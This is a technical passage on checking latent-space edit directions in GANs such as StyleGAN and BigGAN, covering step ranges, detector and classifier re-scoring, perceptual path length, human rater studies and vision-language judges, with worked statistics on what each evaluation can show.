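Suppose a code has two numbers. At the starting point, the first number controls identity and the second controls hair, so the best direction for changing hair without changing identity is (0, 1). Further along, a move of (a, b) changes identity by 0.8a + 0.6b, while hair still changes by b. Continuing along (0, 1) would now change identity by 0.6 per unit. Recalculating the direction at this point gives (−0.6, 0.8), which keeps identity fixed and changes hair by 0.8 per unit.

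In tests on StyleGAN2, Balakrishnan and colleagues followed six paths from each of 50 faces. Recalculating the direction at each step changed identity less than following a straight line did, without reducing the changes in hair or facial geometry. The comparison measured identity with the same recognition network that the method uses to keep identity fixed, so the improvement might be smaller if measured with a different network.

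The curved paths lost their advantage on single attributes. For age, pose, smile and gender, they often matched straight directions from an SVM or a regression but failed more frequently, particularly on gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that a small move often barely changes such an attribute, so the local calculation has little information to use. A straight direction fitted to thousands of faces avoids this problem.

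The calculation is slow because each step needs one image for every number in the code, plus one more. For faces, each step took 15 to 50 seconds. Straight directions remain the sensible default for editing smiles or age. The extra work is easier to justify when an edit has to preserve something complex, such as identity.

Recalculating the direction may also make the choice of latent space less important. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) used gradients to guide edits in StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2. Edits in Z and W did not differ significantly in image quality or in how well they preserved identity, but edits in W reached the target attribute faster.

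### Choosing and reporting a step range

No single number works as a limit for every axis, so each one needs its own test. The following procedure draws on the measurements above:

1. **Put the steps on a common scale.** Give the direction a length of one. In Z, the step then counts standard deviations. In W, measure the positions of several thousand random codes along the direction and divide each step by their standard deviation. For a vector w whose length isn't one, the real step is α‖w‖.
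2. **Choose the starting codes at random**, before looking at any edits, and include every class that the axis is supposed to work on. Keep the truncation setting and any added noise the same throughout.
3. **Generate images at regular steps in both directions**, for example at every whole number from −8 to 8. Record the final position, nᵀz + α, as well as the step.
4. **Measure three things at each step**: the property in the axis's name, the properties that should stay the same, and image quality. FID needs a large set of images and rises for unusual compositions, so look at a random sample of the pictures too.
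5. **Set the limit where the first of these measures fails.** Fix the thresholds in advance, as Jahanian and colleagues did with an FID of 22, but choose values that suit the generator and dataset. Set the two ends separately, because zooming in and zooming out affected FID differently in BigGAN.
6. **Report the range together with the conditions**: the generator version, the latent space, the layers edited, the truncation setting, the number of starting codes and the share that failed before the limit. Give separate ranges for classes that behave differently. For a curved path, report both its length and the distance between its ends.

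## Checking an axis with detectors and classifiers

To check whether a zoom axis changes the size of objects, researchers have to measure them in hundreds or thousands of images. They use object detectors or saliency models to measure size and position, and classifiers to detect attributes such as smiling. These are also neural networks and make mistakes, some of which make an axis look better than it is.

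### Measuring size and position

Jahanian and colleagues measured zoom and shift in BigGAN images with MobileNet-SSD, a detector that draws boxes around the objects it recognises. In each image they took the most probable box for the image's class. They used the box's area, as a share of the image, to measure zoom, and its centre to measure shift. A twofold zoom quadruples the area if the object still fits in the frame.

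The averages cover only classes that the detector can recognise and images in which it found the object. A badly distorted dog is harder to detect, so at large steps the averages may mostly describe the edits that worked. Jahanian and colleagues lowered BigGAN's truncation threshold to 0.5 when they compared different steps, to help the detector. This makes the images more typical, so an axis may behave differently on the full range of images. In their plots for zoomed StyleGAN faces, a zero means that a separate detector found no face, not that the face was tiny.

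Boxes also give misleading measurements when the frame cuts off an object. Suppose a dog stands in the middle of the image and takes up 40% of its width. If an edit moves the dog right by 40% of the image's width, a quarter of the dog leaves the picture. The center of the box around the visible part moves by only 35%, and the box's area shrinks by a quarter, so a perfect shift looks like a weaker shift with some zooming out.

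Plumerault and colleagues instead used a saliency model. The centre of the salient pixels gives the object's position, and their share of the image gives its size. This works for classes that no detector was trained on, but the image must still contain a definite object. The model also doesn't identify the object, so if a zoom direction turned a dog into a cat, the saliency measurement would look normal, whereas a dog detector might drop the image.

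| | Object detector | Saliency model |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Area of the box | Share of salient pixels |
| Shift | Centre of the box | Centre of the salient pixels |
| Images left out | Unknown classes and failed detections | Classes without a definite object |
| Likely misreadings | Objects cut off by the frame, or a box that jumps between two objects | Objects that fill the frame, or a centre that falls between two objects |

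Both methods can register a turn as a zoom, because a dog takes up more of the picture from the side than from the front.

A simple way to check a detector or classifier is to enlarge or shift some generated images by known amounts with ordinary software and measure the results. If a software zoom of 1.5 times measures as 1.3, the tool underestimates zoom, so a similar reading for the latent axis doesn't show that the axis is weak. Researchers should also report the share of images with a successful detection at each step.

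### Reading a re-scoring matrix

The usual check for attributes is re-scoring. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this in *InterFaceGAN*, the longer version of their paper on face directions. They moved 2,000 generated faces along each direction and scored them before and after with their ResNet-50 classifier. The average changes form a matrix with a row for each direction and a column for each score. The diagonal shows how much each direction changes the property it is named after, and the other entries show its side effects.

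Shen and Zhou published the matrix for InterFaceGAN's PGGAN directions alongside one for SeFa. The tables below give four of the five scores. A positive gender score means a more masculine face.

InterFaceGAN, which found its directions from labels:

| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Gender | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
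| Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Eyeglasses | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Smile | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

SeFa, which calculated its directions from the weights:

| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
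| Smile | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

Pose is the clearest success. The pose directions from both methods change the pose score by about 0.5 and change no other score in the tables by more than 0.11.

InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction is much less specific. It raises the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24, so someone who saw this row without its label would probably call the direction "gender".

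In Shen and Zhou's table, SeFa's rows for gender and eyeglasses are identical because both labels refer to the same direction, though their text describes it as the direction for age and eyeglasses. This direction makes faces more masculine and older but hardly changes the eyeglasses score. The "smile" direction has a larger effect on the eyeglasses score, which it lowers.

The matrix can also be used to combine two directions into cleaner ones. SeFa's "gender" direction raises both gender and age, while its "age" direction raises age and lowers gender. If the changes simply add up, half a step along each would raise age by 0.40 and gender by 0.15. Half a step along "gender" and half a step backwards along "age" would raise gender by 0.40 and age by only 0.06.

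Comparing entries across columns requires care because some scores change more easily than others. Shen and colleagues note that the PGGAN age direction barely affects the eyeglasses score (0.08), whereas the eyeglasses direction raises the age score a lot (0.19). But the eyeglasses direction raises the eyeglasses score by only 0.24, and the age direction raises it by a third as much.

Their linear model gives a way to correct for this. A step of α along direction i should change score j by

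λⱼ α nᵢᵀnⱼ

Each diagonal entry is λⱼα, because nⱼᵀnⱼ is 1. Dividing an entry by the diagonal entry in its column therefore gives the cosine between the two directions, if every row uses the same step. For age and eyeglasses, the results are 0.33 and 0.38, so most of the asymmetry disappears, and both are close to the true cosine of 0.38. For gender and eyeglasses, they are 0.33 and 0.63, although the true cosine is 0.52. The linear model doesn't explain that difference. One possible reason is that most PGGAN faces are far from having eyeglasses, so a moderate step leaves their eyeglasses scores near zero.

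An average near zero can also hide large changes. A direction would score 0.00 if it added eyeglasses to half of the faces without them and removed them from the same number of faces with them. Reporting the spread of the changes next to the average would reveal this.

### When the classifier learned from similar photographs

The classifier was trained on CelebA and PGGAN on CelebA-HQ, which is drawn from the same collection. Because age and gender are correlated in these photographs, the classifier may treat grey hair as weak evidence that a person is male. An edit that only turned hair grey would then raise the gender score too, and the matrix would show an entanglement that a viewer wouldn't see.

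Shen and colleagues compared the correlations between attributes in the CelebA-HQ photographs with those in PGGAN's images and found them very close. They concluded that the generator learned the correlations from the photographs. This is plausible, but they scored both sets with the same classifier, whose errors would appear in both.

Some evidence also suggests that the classifier doesn't simply impose its own correlations. According to its scores, smiling and gender are almost unrelated in CelebA-HQ but related in FFHQ, the photographs used to train StyleGAN. Moving towards "male" lowered the smile score by 0.07 in PGGAN and by 0.24 in StyleGAN's Z space. A fixed bias in the classifier would be unlikely to produce such different results.

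The best remedy is a second classifier trained on different photographs, preferably ones in which men and women of all ages are equally likely to wear eyeglasses. Using the CelebA classifier on an FFHQ generator helps somewhat, but FFHQ covers a wider range of ages, and the classifier may be less reliable on children. A new network trained on the old labels, like the one used to evaluate the edits of Kulkarni and colleagues, is less useful.

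InterFaceGAN has a further problem, because the same classifier labelled the faces used to find the directions. If that classifier had mistaken dark eye sockets for eyeglasses, the SVM would have found a direction for dark eye sockets, and re-scoring would have confirmed that it raises the eyeglasses score. Testing on new faces wouldn't reveal this mistake. SeFa didn't use a classifier to find its directions, so the comparison between the two matrices somewhat favours InterFaceGAN. One classifier should supply the labels and another the scores, and people should check a sample of the images.

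### Changes that have no score

A re-scoring matrix has columns only for properties that have a classifier. Shen and colleagues met this limit when they applied their directions to separate groups of StyleGAN's layers. In the last ten layers, no direction changed the score for its own property by more than 0.04. Those layers mainly control textures such as skin colour and background, and the team had no classifier for these. An edit that recoloured the whole background could therefore produce a row of zeros.

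Some changes that the detectors and classifiers don't measure are easy to measure directly. For example, Jahanian and colleagues checked colour edits by sampling 100 random pixels from each image before and after the step. For changes that are hard to list in advance, one can compare whole images using LPIPS, or compare only the regions that the edit should leave unchanged.

For faces, a recognition network can check whether the person still looks the same after an edit. Shen and colleagues used one that turns each face into 256 numbers, and measured the distance between the original and edited faces on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists these distances beside the change in each direction's own score.

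| Direction | PGGAN, own score | PGGAN, identity | StyleGAN W, own score | StyleGAN W, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The two age directions change the age score by similar amounts, but the one in PGGAN changes identity almost twice as much. Ageing alone probably doesn't explain that, so the PGGAN edit seems to change other things about the face. The eyeglasses direction in PGGAN also changes identity more, even though it has a weaker effect on eyeglasses. However, the generators were trained on different photographs, which could explain part of the difference.

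Eyeglasses or a turned head can worsen a face recognition match, so some of the identity distance in those rows is expected. Face recognition also detected almost none of the change from edits in StyleGAN's last ten layers, where the identity distance was only 0.01 for all five directions.

### Path length and linear separability

Karras and colleagues compared latent spaces by perceptual path length and linear separability. Path length needs no labels. It takes two random codes w₁ and w₂, picks a random point t on the line between them, and compares the images at t and slightly further along:

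E[ d(G(w at t), G(w at t + ε)) / ε² ]

Here d is a perceptual distance like LPIPS, and ε is 0.0001. The formula divides by ε² because, for small changes, d grows with the square of the change. Karras and colleagues averaged over 100,000 samples and, for faces, cropped out most of the background. If a path between two faces without eyeglasses passes through faces with them, it is longer than it needs to be.

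Linear separability does need labels, which come from classifiers trained on CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes. The score depends on how well a flat boundary in the latent space predicts each label:

exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ))

where Yᵢ is the classifier's label for attribute i, Xᵢ is the side of the boundary on which the code lies, and H measures how uncertain the label remains once the side is known. A boundary that always predicts the label adds nothing to the sum. A useless boundary for an attribute that half of the faces have adds 0.69, which doubles the score.

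With natural logarithms, StyleGAN's score of 3.79 in W corresponds to a small average uncertainty of 0.033 per attribute, and the improved PGGAN's 10.78 corresponds to 0.059, which is also small. Rare attributes also contribute little uncertainty. If only 1% of the faces have an attribute, even a useless boundary adds at most 0.056.

Both scores describe a whole space, so they can help someone choose between Z and W but can't confirm that any one axis is named correctly. A direction that steadily adds wrinkles and eyeglasses together could still have a short path. During StyleGAN's training, FID kept improving while path length slowly worsened, so the version with the best images may not be the best one for editing.

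### Does the change exist in real photographs?

Voynov and Babenko proposed a check for single directions that uses real photographs but no labels. Direction Variation Naturalness (DVN) rests on the idea that a natural property, such as brightness, should divide real photographs in the same way as it divides generated ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate 3,200 images, some with the code moved 6 units forwards along the direction and the others with it moved 6 units backwards.
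2. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Use that classifier to sort 3,200 real photographs into the same two groups.
4. Train a new classifier on the sorted photographs only, and test it on the generated images from the first step.

The DVN is the accuracy of the second classifier, and guessing would give about 0.5. For a brightness direction, the first classifier would sort the photographs into bright and dark, and the second could learn brightness from that sorting. If the direction produced a change that real photographs don't contain, the sorting would be close to arbitrary and the second classifier should do badly.

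| | PGGAN, all directions | PGGAN, top 50 | BigGAN, all directions | BigGAN, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Coordinate | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Voynov and Babenko's method | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The trained directions are clearly ahead in PGGAN, but in BigGAN they tie with random directions at 0.71 and lead by only 0.01 among the top 50. DVN is therefore no real evidence that the method found more natural directions in BigGAN than chance would. BigGAN's coordinates also have a lower DVN than random directions, although Voynov and Babenko's human raters strongly preferred the coordinates.

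The weakness probably lies in DVN as much as in the directions. The procedure doesn't require a direction to change only one property. Real photographs vary in many ways at once, so a direction that makes objects both larger and brighter could divide them quite well, and the second classifier could then score highly by using brightness alone.

Voynov and Babenko used DVN to sort their directions before looking through them. Looking through 128 directions took one person about ten minutes. DVN seems reasonable for deciding which directions to look at first, but too weak for deciding which to keep.

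### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it could name the difference between two images or check a proposed name without a classifier for each property. Researchers now often use such models to evaluate image edits. The reliability tests described here used edits made from written instructions, and the models' judgments could match people's better or worse for latent axes.

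Model judges' scores match people's most closely on whether the requested change happened. In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), four people scored 200 edits, and the best judge's scores had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.84 for how well an edit followed the reasoning in its instruction, but only 0.41 for visual plausibility. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compared a model with three people on 100 edits and found correlations of 0.66 for fulfilling the instruction, 0.59 for preserving everything else, and 0.43 for quality. On average, the model gave higher scores than people did for fulfilment and lower scores for preservation. With an uncalibrated pass mark, such a judge could accept axes that don't do what their names suggest and reject others for side effects that people wouldn't mind.

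Agreement with human judges also depends on the model. In *VETO* (2026), five people judged whether 300 edits had succeeded. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of them and Qwen on 71.9%. Pairs of people agreed 82.1% of the time on average, but this doesn't show that Gemini judges better than a person, because it is easier to agree with a majority of five than with one individual. In *GRADE* (2026), automatic scores differed from the average of five experts' scores by around 10% of the scale.

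Measurements can make these judges more accurate. In *EditAgent*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the model Qwen3.8-27B picked a usable result from two to four candidates for each of 600 edits. Five professional retouchers had marked which candidates were usable. The table gives the percentages for edits with at least one usable candidate.

| What the model received | Geometry | Light and colour | All edits |
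|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 66.4 | 54.2 | 71.6 |
| All candidates together | 78.6 | 47.2 | 73.6 |
| All candidates with measurements | 81.4 | 64.4 | 81.3 |

The measurements included colour shifts, geometry, close-ups and maps of the changed pixels. Showing the candidates side by side helped with geometry but hurt with light and colour, where the correct change is often small. Giving the model the detector's box or the pixel averages along with the images would therefore make sense for a zoom or brightness axis.

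These models' judgments can also depend on things unrelated to the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges on 1,196 edits. Swapping the order of two candidates reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's decisions, compared with 1.0% to 10.5% when the same question was repeated. An invented majority opinion raised the ratings that all five judges gave. A small sticker on the image also shifted the scores, though a sticker may be a legitimate reason for a lower score.

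An axis's name could act as a similar hint, so it is safer to ask the model what changed before giving it the name. Each pair of images should appear in both orders, and the model's answer should switch from "closer" to "further away" when the order is reversed. Huang and colleagues also measured how much the scores varied when nothing had changed, and checked that the models they used to verify the images detected deliberate damage. For a zoom axis, the equivalent controls are pairs of identical images and pairs in which ordinary software zoomed one image.

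## Checking an axis with human raters

Whether an axis is well named depends partly on what people see when a code moves along it, so several groups have shown edited images to human raters. Some of their tests were much harder to pass than others. In most studies, raters only had to approve a direction, but in one they had to pick the named change out of four.

### Eleven raters and two questions

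Voynov and Babenko recruited eleven raters, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision. They drew ten random codes for each rater and, for each direction, made a chart of the images as every code moved along it from −8 to 8. The rater then answered yes or no to whether the direction works consistently for different codes and whether it affects a single factor that is easy to interpret. A direction scored 1 if both answers were yes and 0 otherwise. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average over all raters and directions.

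The raters judged three sets of directions for each generator: the ones learned with a reconstructor, random perpendicular ones, and single coordinates of the code. All three sets used the same codes, so no set had easier images. The study covered PGGAN, BigGAN, and two smaller GANs that generate handwritten digits and anime faces. The table also gives the reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA), which is how often a network correctly identifies the direction that produced an edit.

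| | Digits | Anime faces | PGGAN | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RCA, coordinate | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RCA, learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| MOS, random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| MOS, coordinate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| MOS, learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Raters clearly preferred the learned directions for digits and anime faces. For each of the two larger generators, one baseline did almost as well. In BigGAN, plain coordinates scored 0.66 and learned directions scored 0.69, while in PGGAN, random directions scored 0.29 and learned directions scored 0.30.

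### How much could be chance

Voynov and Babenko give no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that every rater judged all 120 directions in each BigGAN set, which makes 1,320 marks per set. These marks aren't independent, because a clean zoom that satisfies one rater will probably satisfy the others. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' marks for the same direction, then N directions and m raters provide as much information as

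n = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent marks. The 95% margin for the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ is then

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The correlation ρ is unknown, so the table covers the range from no correlation to perfect agreement. It assumes 200 directions per set for PGGAN.

| Correlation between raters | BigGAN, learned minus coordinate: 0.03 | PGGAN, learned minus random: 0.01 |
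|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.03 |
| 0.5 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.07 |
| 1 | ± 0.12 | ± 0.09 |

Both differences are smaller than the margin in every row, so the study gives no good evidence that trained directions did better than coordinate directions in BigGAN or random directions in PGGAN. The difference in BigGAN is about four directions out of 120.

The estimate treats the two sets as independent samples, but the same people rated the same codes in both, so the real margins are probably somewhat narrower. However, a second training run could have produced a better or worse set of directions, and the estimate accounts for that only loosely. The other large differences aren't in doubt. For example, learned directions beat random ones in BigGAN by 0.50, several times the widest margin.

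### Easy to tell apart, hard to interpret

The anime faces are the clearest evidence that directions can have a high reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) without being interpretable. The reconstructor correctly identified random directions 85% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing among the 128, but human raters gave them a mean opinion score (MOS) of 0.00. Each random direction probably mixes several changes in proportions distinctive enough for the reconstructor to recognise.

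In BigGAN, RCA and MOS rank the baselines in opposite orders. Coordinate directions were harder to tell apart than random directions (RCA of 0.66 against 0.76), but raters approved of them more than three times as often. Across the twelve combinations of generator and direction set, the correlation between RCA and MOS is only about 0.2.

Voynov and Babenko also varied the weight of the loss term that trains the reconstructor to estimate the size of the shift. For digits, removing the term left RCA at 0.88 but lowered MOS from 0.47 to 0.27. A weight of 2, eight times the usual value, lowered RCA to 0.75 and MOS to 0.25.

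Their tests of K, the number of directions trained together, point the same way:

| Generator | K | RCA | MOS | MOS × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 15 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 5 |
| BigGAN | 30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 9 |
| BigGAN | 60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 23 |
| BigGAN | 90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 68 |
| BigGAN | 120 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 83 |
| Digits | 16 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Digits | 32 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 19 |
| Digits | 64 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 30 |
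| Digits | 128 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 59 |

With only 15 directions in BigGAN, the reconstructor was almost always right, but raters rejected 70% of the directions. Voynov and Babenko explain that a small K makes the classification so easy that training doesn't have to separate the factors. This explanation fits the BigGAN results better than the digit results, where MOS hardly depended on K.

The last column is their count of interpretable directions. It equals MOS times K, rounded, so it isn't the number of directions that most raters approved. It also includes duplicates, which they say become common when K is large. Between K = 60 and K = 90, the BigGAN count rose by 45, although K rose by only 30. Either the larger run also improved the other directions, or results vary a lot from run to run. Repeated runs at each K would show which explanation is right.

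### Why BigGAN's coordinates do well

The raters also sorted the interpretable BigGAN directions by type:

| Type | Random | Coordinate | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Colour | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Texture | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

All the geometric random directions were zooms. If the study used 120 random directions, these shares imply about 19 zooms, so a search through a hundred random directions in BigGAN should find around 16. Finding a zoom is therefore weak evidence that a search method works. Zoom may turn up so often because its effect is so strong. A step of 8 in a random direction typically moves the code only about 0.7 along any particular axis, but that may be enough to produce a noticeable zoom.

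In BigGAN, the learned set had nearly the same MOS as the coordinates, but by the same calculation it contained about 37 geometric directions, compared with 13 among the coordinates. There is therefore a better reason to train when looking for movement or rotation than when looking for colour changes, which could be found by trying the coordinates.

The coordinates do surprisingly well, given that Härkönen and colleagues argue that coordinates of z are equivalent to random directions. This may be because a single coordinate changes only one of the original BigGAN's six chunks, whereas a random direction changes them all, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

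Three results fit this explanation:

- The first chunk helps produce the 4×4 grid where the layout starts, and it holds 20 of the 120 coordinates, or 17%. Geometry also makes up 17% of the interpretable coordinates.
- PGGAN has no chunks, and its coordinates did no better than random directions.
- Peebles and colleagues found that some single BigGAN coordinates controlled lighting and background removal better than their trained directions.

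The match at 17% could be a coincidence. A direct test would use random directions confined to one chunk. If raters approved about two-thirds of them, the chunks rather than the individual coordinates would explain the high score. If so, coordinates should lose their advantage in BigGAN-deep, which has no chunks.

### SeFa's ten annotators

Shen and Zhou had ten annotators assess SeFa's directions in StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. For each dataset, they edited 2,000 images with the top 50 directions from each of three groups of layers. The annotators reported how many directions caused an obvious change and how many were semantically meaningful.

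| Dataset | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
| Street scenes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

The caption probably has the two counts swapped. According to the caption, the number before the slash counts obvious changes and the number after it counts meaningful directions. For anime faces in the later layers, that would mean all 50 directions were meaningful, although 12 of them caused no obvious change. More likely, all 50 caused an obvious change and people found 38 of them meaningful.

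Of the 750 directions, 323 (43%) were meaningful if the labels are swapped, or 401 (53%) if the caption is right. Either way, the first two layers have far fewer meaningful directions than the later ones, at most 15 out of 50 for any dataset.

The annotators saw no random directions, so neither percentage shows that SeFa works better than chance. This omission matters because people noticed a change nearly 90% of the time when Wang and Ponce showed them random directions in similar generators. Shen and Zhou also give only one count per cell and don't explain how they combined ten people's answers.

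Other studies share this weakness. Yüksel and colleagues reported that raters approved of LatentCLR's directions for one class of bird, and the 25 participants in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* rated the top ten directions from that paper's method, GANSpace and SeFa on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a comparison can show which method people prefer, but it can't show how much any of them improves on random directions unless people rate those too.

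### Descriptions in people's own words

Schwettmann and colleagues had people name the changes first, then built the directions. They used a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene, and studied cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

They wanted each starting direction to change only a few things. Starting from a random unit vector d, they used gradient descent to minimize the change in a chosen layer's output, ‖g\* − g‖², where g and g\* are the outputs before and after adding d to the code. They required directions for different layers to be perpendicular. They found 20 directions for each of 64 codes and applied them with a step of 6 in all four classes, producing 5,120 pairs of images. A paid crowdworker described the main changes in each pair in one or two sentences.

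The descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms after cleaning, of which 1,372 appeared more than once. Most descriptions named several changes, such as snow together with a darker sky. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of one vector for each word in its description, and found those vectors by solving

minimise over E: ‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of D is a direction. The matching row of W has a 1 for every word in that direction's description and a 0 for every other word, and each row of E is the vector for one word. Suppose people describe the direction (0, 1) as "dark" and (0.8, 0.6) as "snow, dark". With λ = 0, the vector for "dark" is (0, 1), and subtracting it from the second direction gives the vector for "snow", (0.8, 0.6) − (0, 1) = (0.8, −0.4). The study used λ = 100, which shrinks the vectors of rare words.

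#### Do people describe the same change?

A separate comparison tested how closely people agree by having ten workers describe each of 600 layer-selective directions, 600 GANSpace directions and 600 random ones. It measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two descriptions, and BLEU, which counts the words and phrases they share.

| Directions | BERTScore | BLEU | Distinct words |
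|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-selective | 0.393 | 7.17 | 3,156 |
| Random | 0.375 | 8.86 | 2,316 |
| GANSpace | 0.343 | 8.24 | 2,975 |

By both measures, people agreed less about GANSpace's directions than about random ones. This counts against the idea that principal components are easy to name, but the comparison puts GANSpace at a disadvantage. Its users normally look at the first few dozen components, while many of the 600 directions in this test may have been minor ones. GANSpace's components also have to work for many codes, whereas each layer-selective direction was made for a single code.

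Raters' descriptions can also match because they are vague. Descriptions of random directions used the smallest vocabulary, so two people may have matched only because both wrote something general about colour. Comparing descriptions of unrelated image pairs would give a baseline for similarity. Without that baseline, or any margins of error, it is hard to know whether a gap of 0.03 is large.

### Picking the named change out of four

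The most demanding test in this literature checks whether a direction's name matches its effect. Schwettmann and colleagues showed workers an original image, a word such as "tree", and four edited versions of the image. One version was edited with the direction for that word, and the other three with directions for other words. A worker who guessed which version matched the word would be right 25% of the time.

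| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes, same class | 60% | 76% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| New class | 37% | 39% | 43% | 37% | 39% |
| Two words combined | 40% | 44% | 51% | 41% | 44% |

A score of 66% on new codes is good evidence that many of the names fit. These workers had to match a word to a change, which is harder than agreeing that a change looks meaningful. The method also worked in a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, where workers chose correctly 61% of the time for barns and 62% for lakes.

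The names were much less reliable in a new class. Schwettmann and colleagues write that people still recognised the right change a majority of the time, but the figure they report is 39%. Words that occurred in both classes' descriptions did better, unsurprisingly, since adding "appliances" to a lake makes little sense.

The 44% accuracy for combined words doesn't show that people could see both changes at once. Suppose a worker has to find "mountain" and "dark" among four images: one with both, one with "mountain" and something else, one with "dark" and something else, and one with neither. A worker who recognises only the mountain has two images to choose from and is right half the time, which is more often than the workers were.

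#### Which words failed

Accuracy on the 20 most frequent words in each class averaged 79% for attributes such as "blue", 64% for objects and 47% for geometry words such as "larger" and "angle".

Schwettmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the same edits, and it did better. It recognised geometric changes 72% of the time and attribute changes 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The geometric directions therefore change the images consistently. People may not have connected the change with the word, but the classifier could also have relied on a side effect.

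Results for single words are imprecise because each rests on 15 answers, one from each of five workers for each of three codes. The 13% for "angle" in kitchens means 2 correct answers. Workers who guessed would get 2 or fewer about 24% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the name misled anyone. Guessing becomes an unlikely explanation only with 8 or more correct answers, which it would produce less than 2% of the time.

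People's average accuracy of 66% is much stronger evidence than the finding that they recognised 94% of the words more often than chance. A word needs only 4 correct answers to exceed the 25% expected by chance, and guessing alone would achieve that for about 54% of words.

### What each design can show

| | Raters | Directions for comparison | Did raters know the method? | Test of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
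| Voynov and Babenko | 11 people with a technical background | Random and coordinate | Not reported | None |
| Shen and Zhou | 10 annotators | None | Only one method shown | None |
| Schwettmann and colleagues, descriptions | Crowdworkers | Random and GANSpace | No, they saw only image pairs | People supply the words |
| Schwettmann and colleagues, choice of four | Crowdworkers | Other named directions | No | Yes |

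Voynov and Babenko have the best baselines, which revealed the tie in BigGAN. But their raters could approve a direction without saying what it did, and they were specialists, who may see "background blur" where other people see a slightly different photograph. The four-way test of Schwettmann and colleagues fixes both problems, but it can miss side effects. If the "snow" direction also adds people, workers can still choose the right image by looking for snow.

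No study includes random baselines, hides from raters which method found each axis, recruits raters from outside the research team, and tests whether the axis's name fits. One study could do all four, and recent work on a related problem suggests how.

### Lessons from rating learned features

Since 2025, many studies have tried to rate the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language and vision models. A feature is a direction in the model's internal values that may not have a meaning people can name, so raters face much the same problem as with latent axes.

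Random baselines have proved at least as important in research on language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a language model's internal values while forcing every feature to stay close to a random starting direction. One copy of GPT-4o-mini described each feature from texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted features, so the 0.90 for ordinary ones is less impressive than it looks alone. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similarly close scores for features from trained language models and from models with random weights.

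People can also judge whether a feature is consistent without being given a name for it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a rater sees five texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the same feature as the other four. Human raters succeeded 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing, but those raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoided this by paying 16 students with no specialist knowledge to repeat its authors' yes, maybe or no ratings.

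Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared three ways of picturing the features of a vision model. Four people and two AI models looked at pictures of 100 features without knowing which method had made them, wrote short descriptions and gave scores from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions of each feature differed in meaning. Their method had the highest scores and the descriptions that differed least, which is more convincing than high scores alone.

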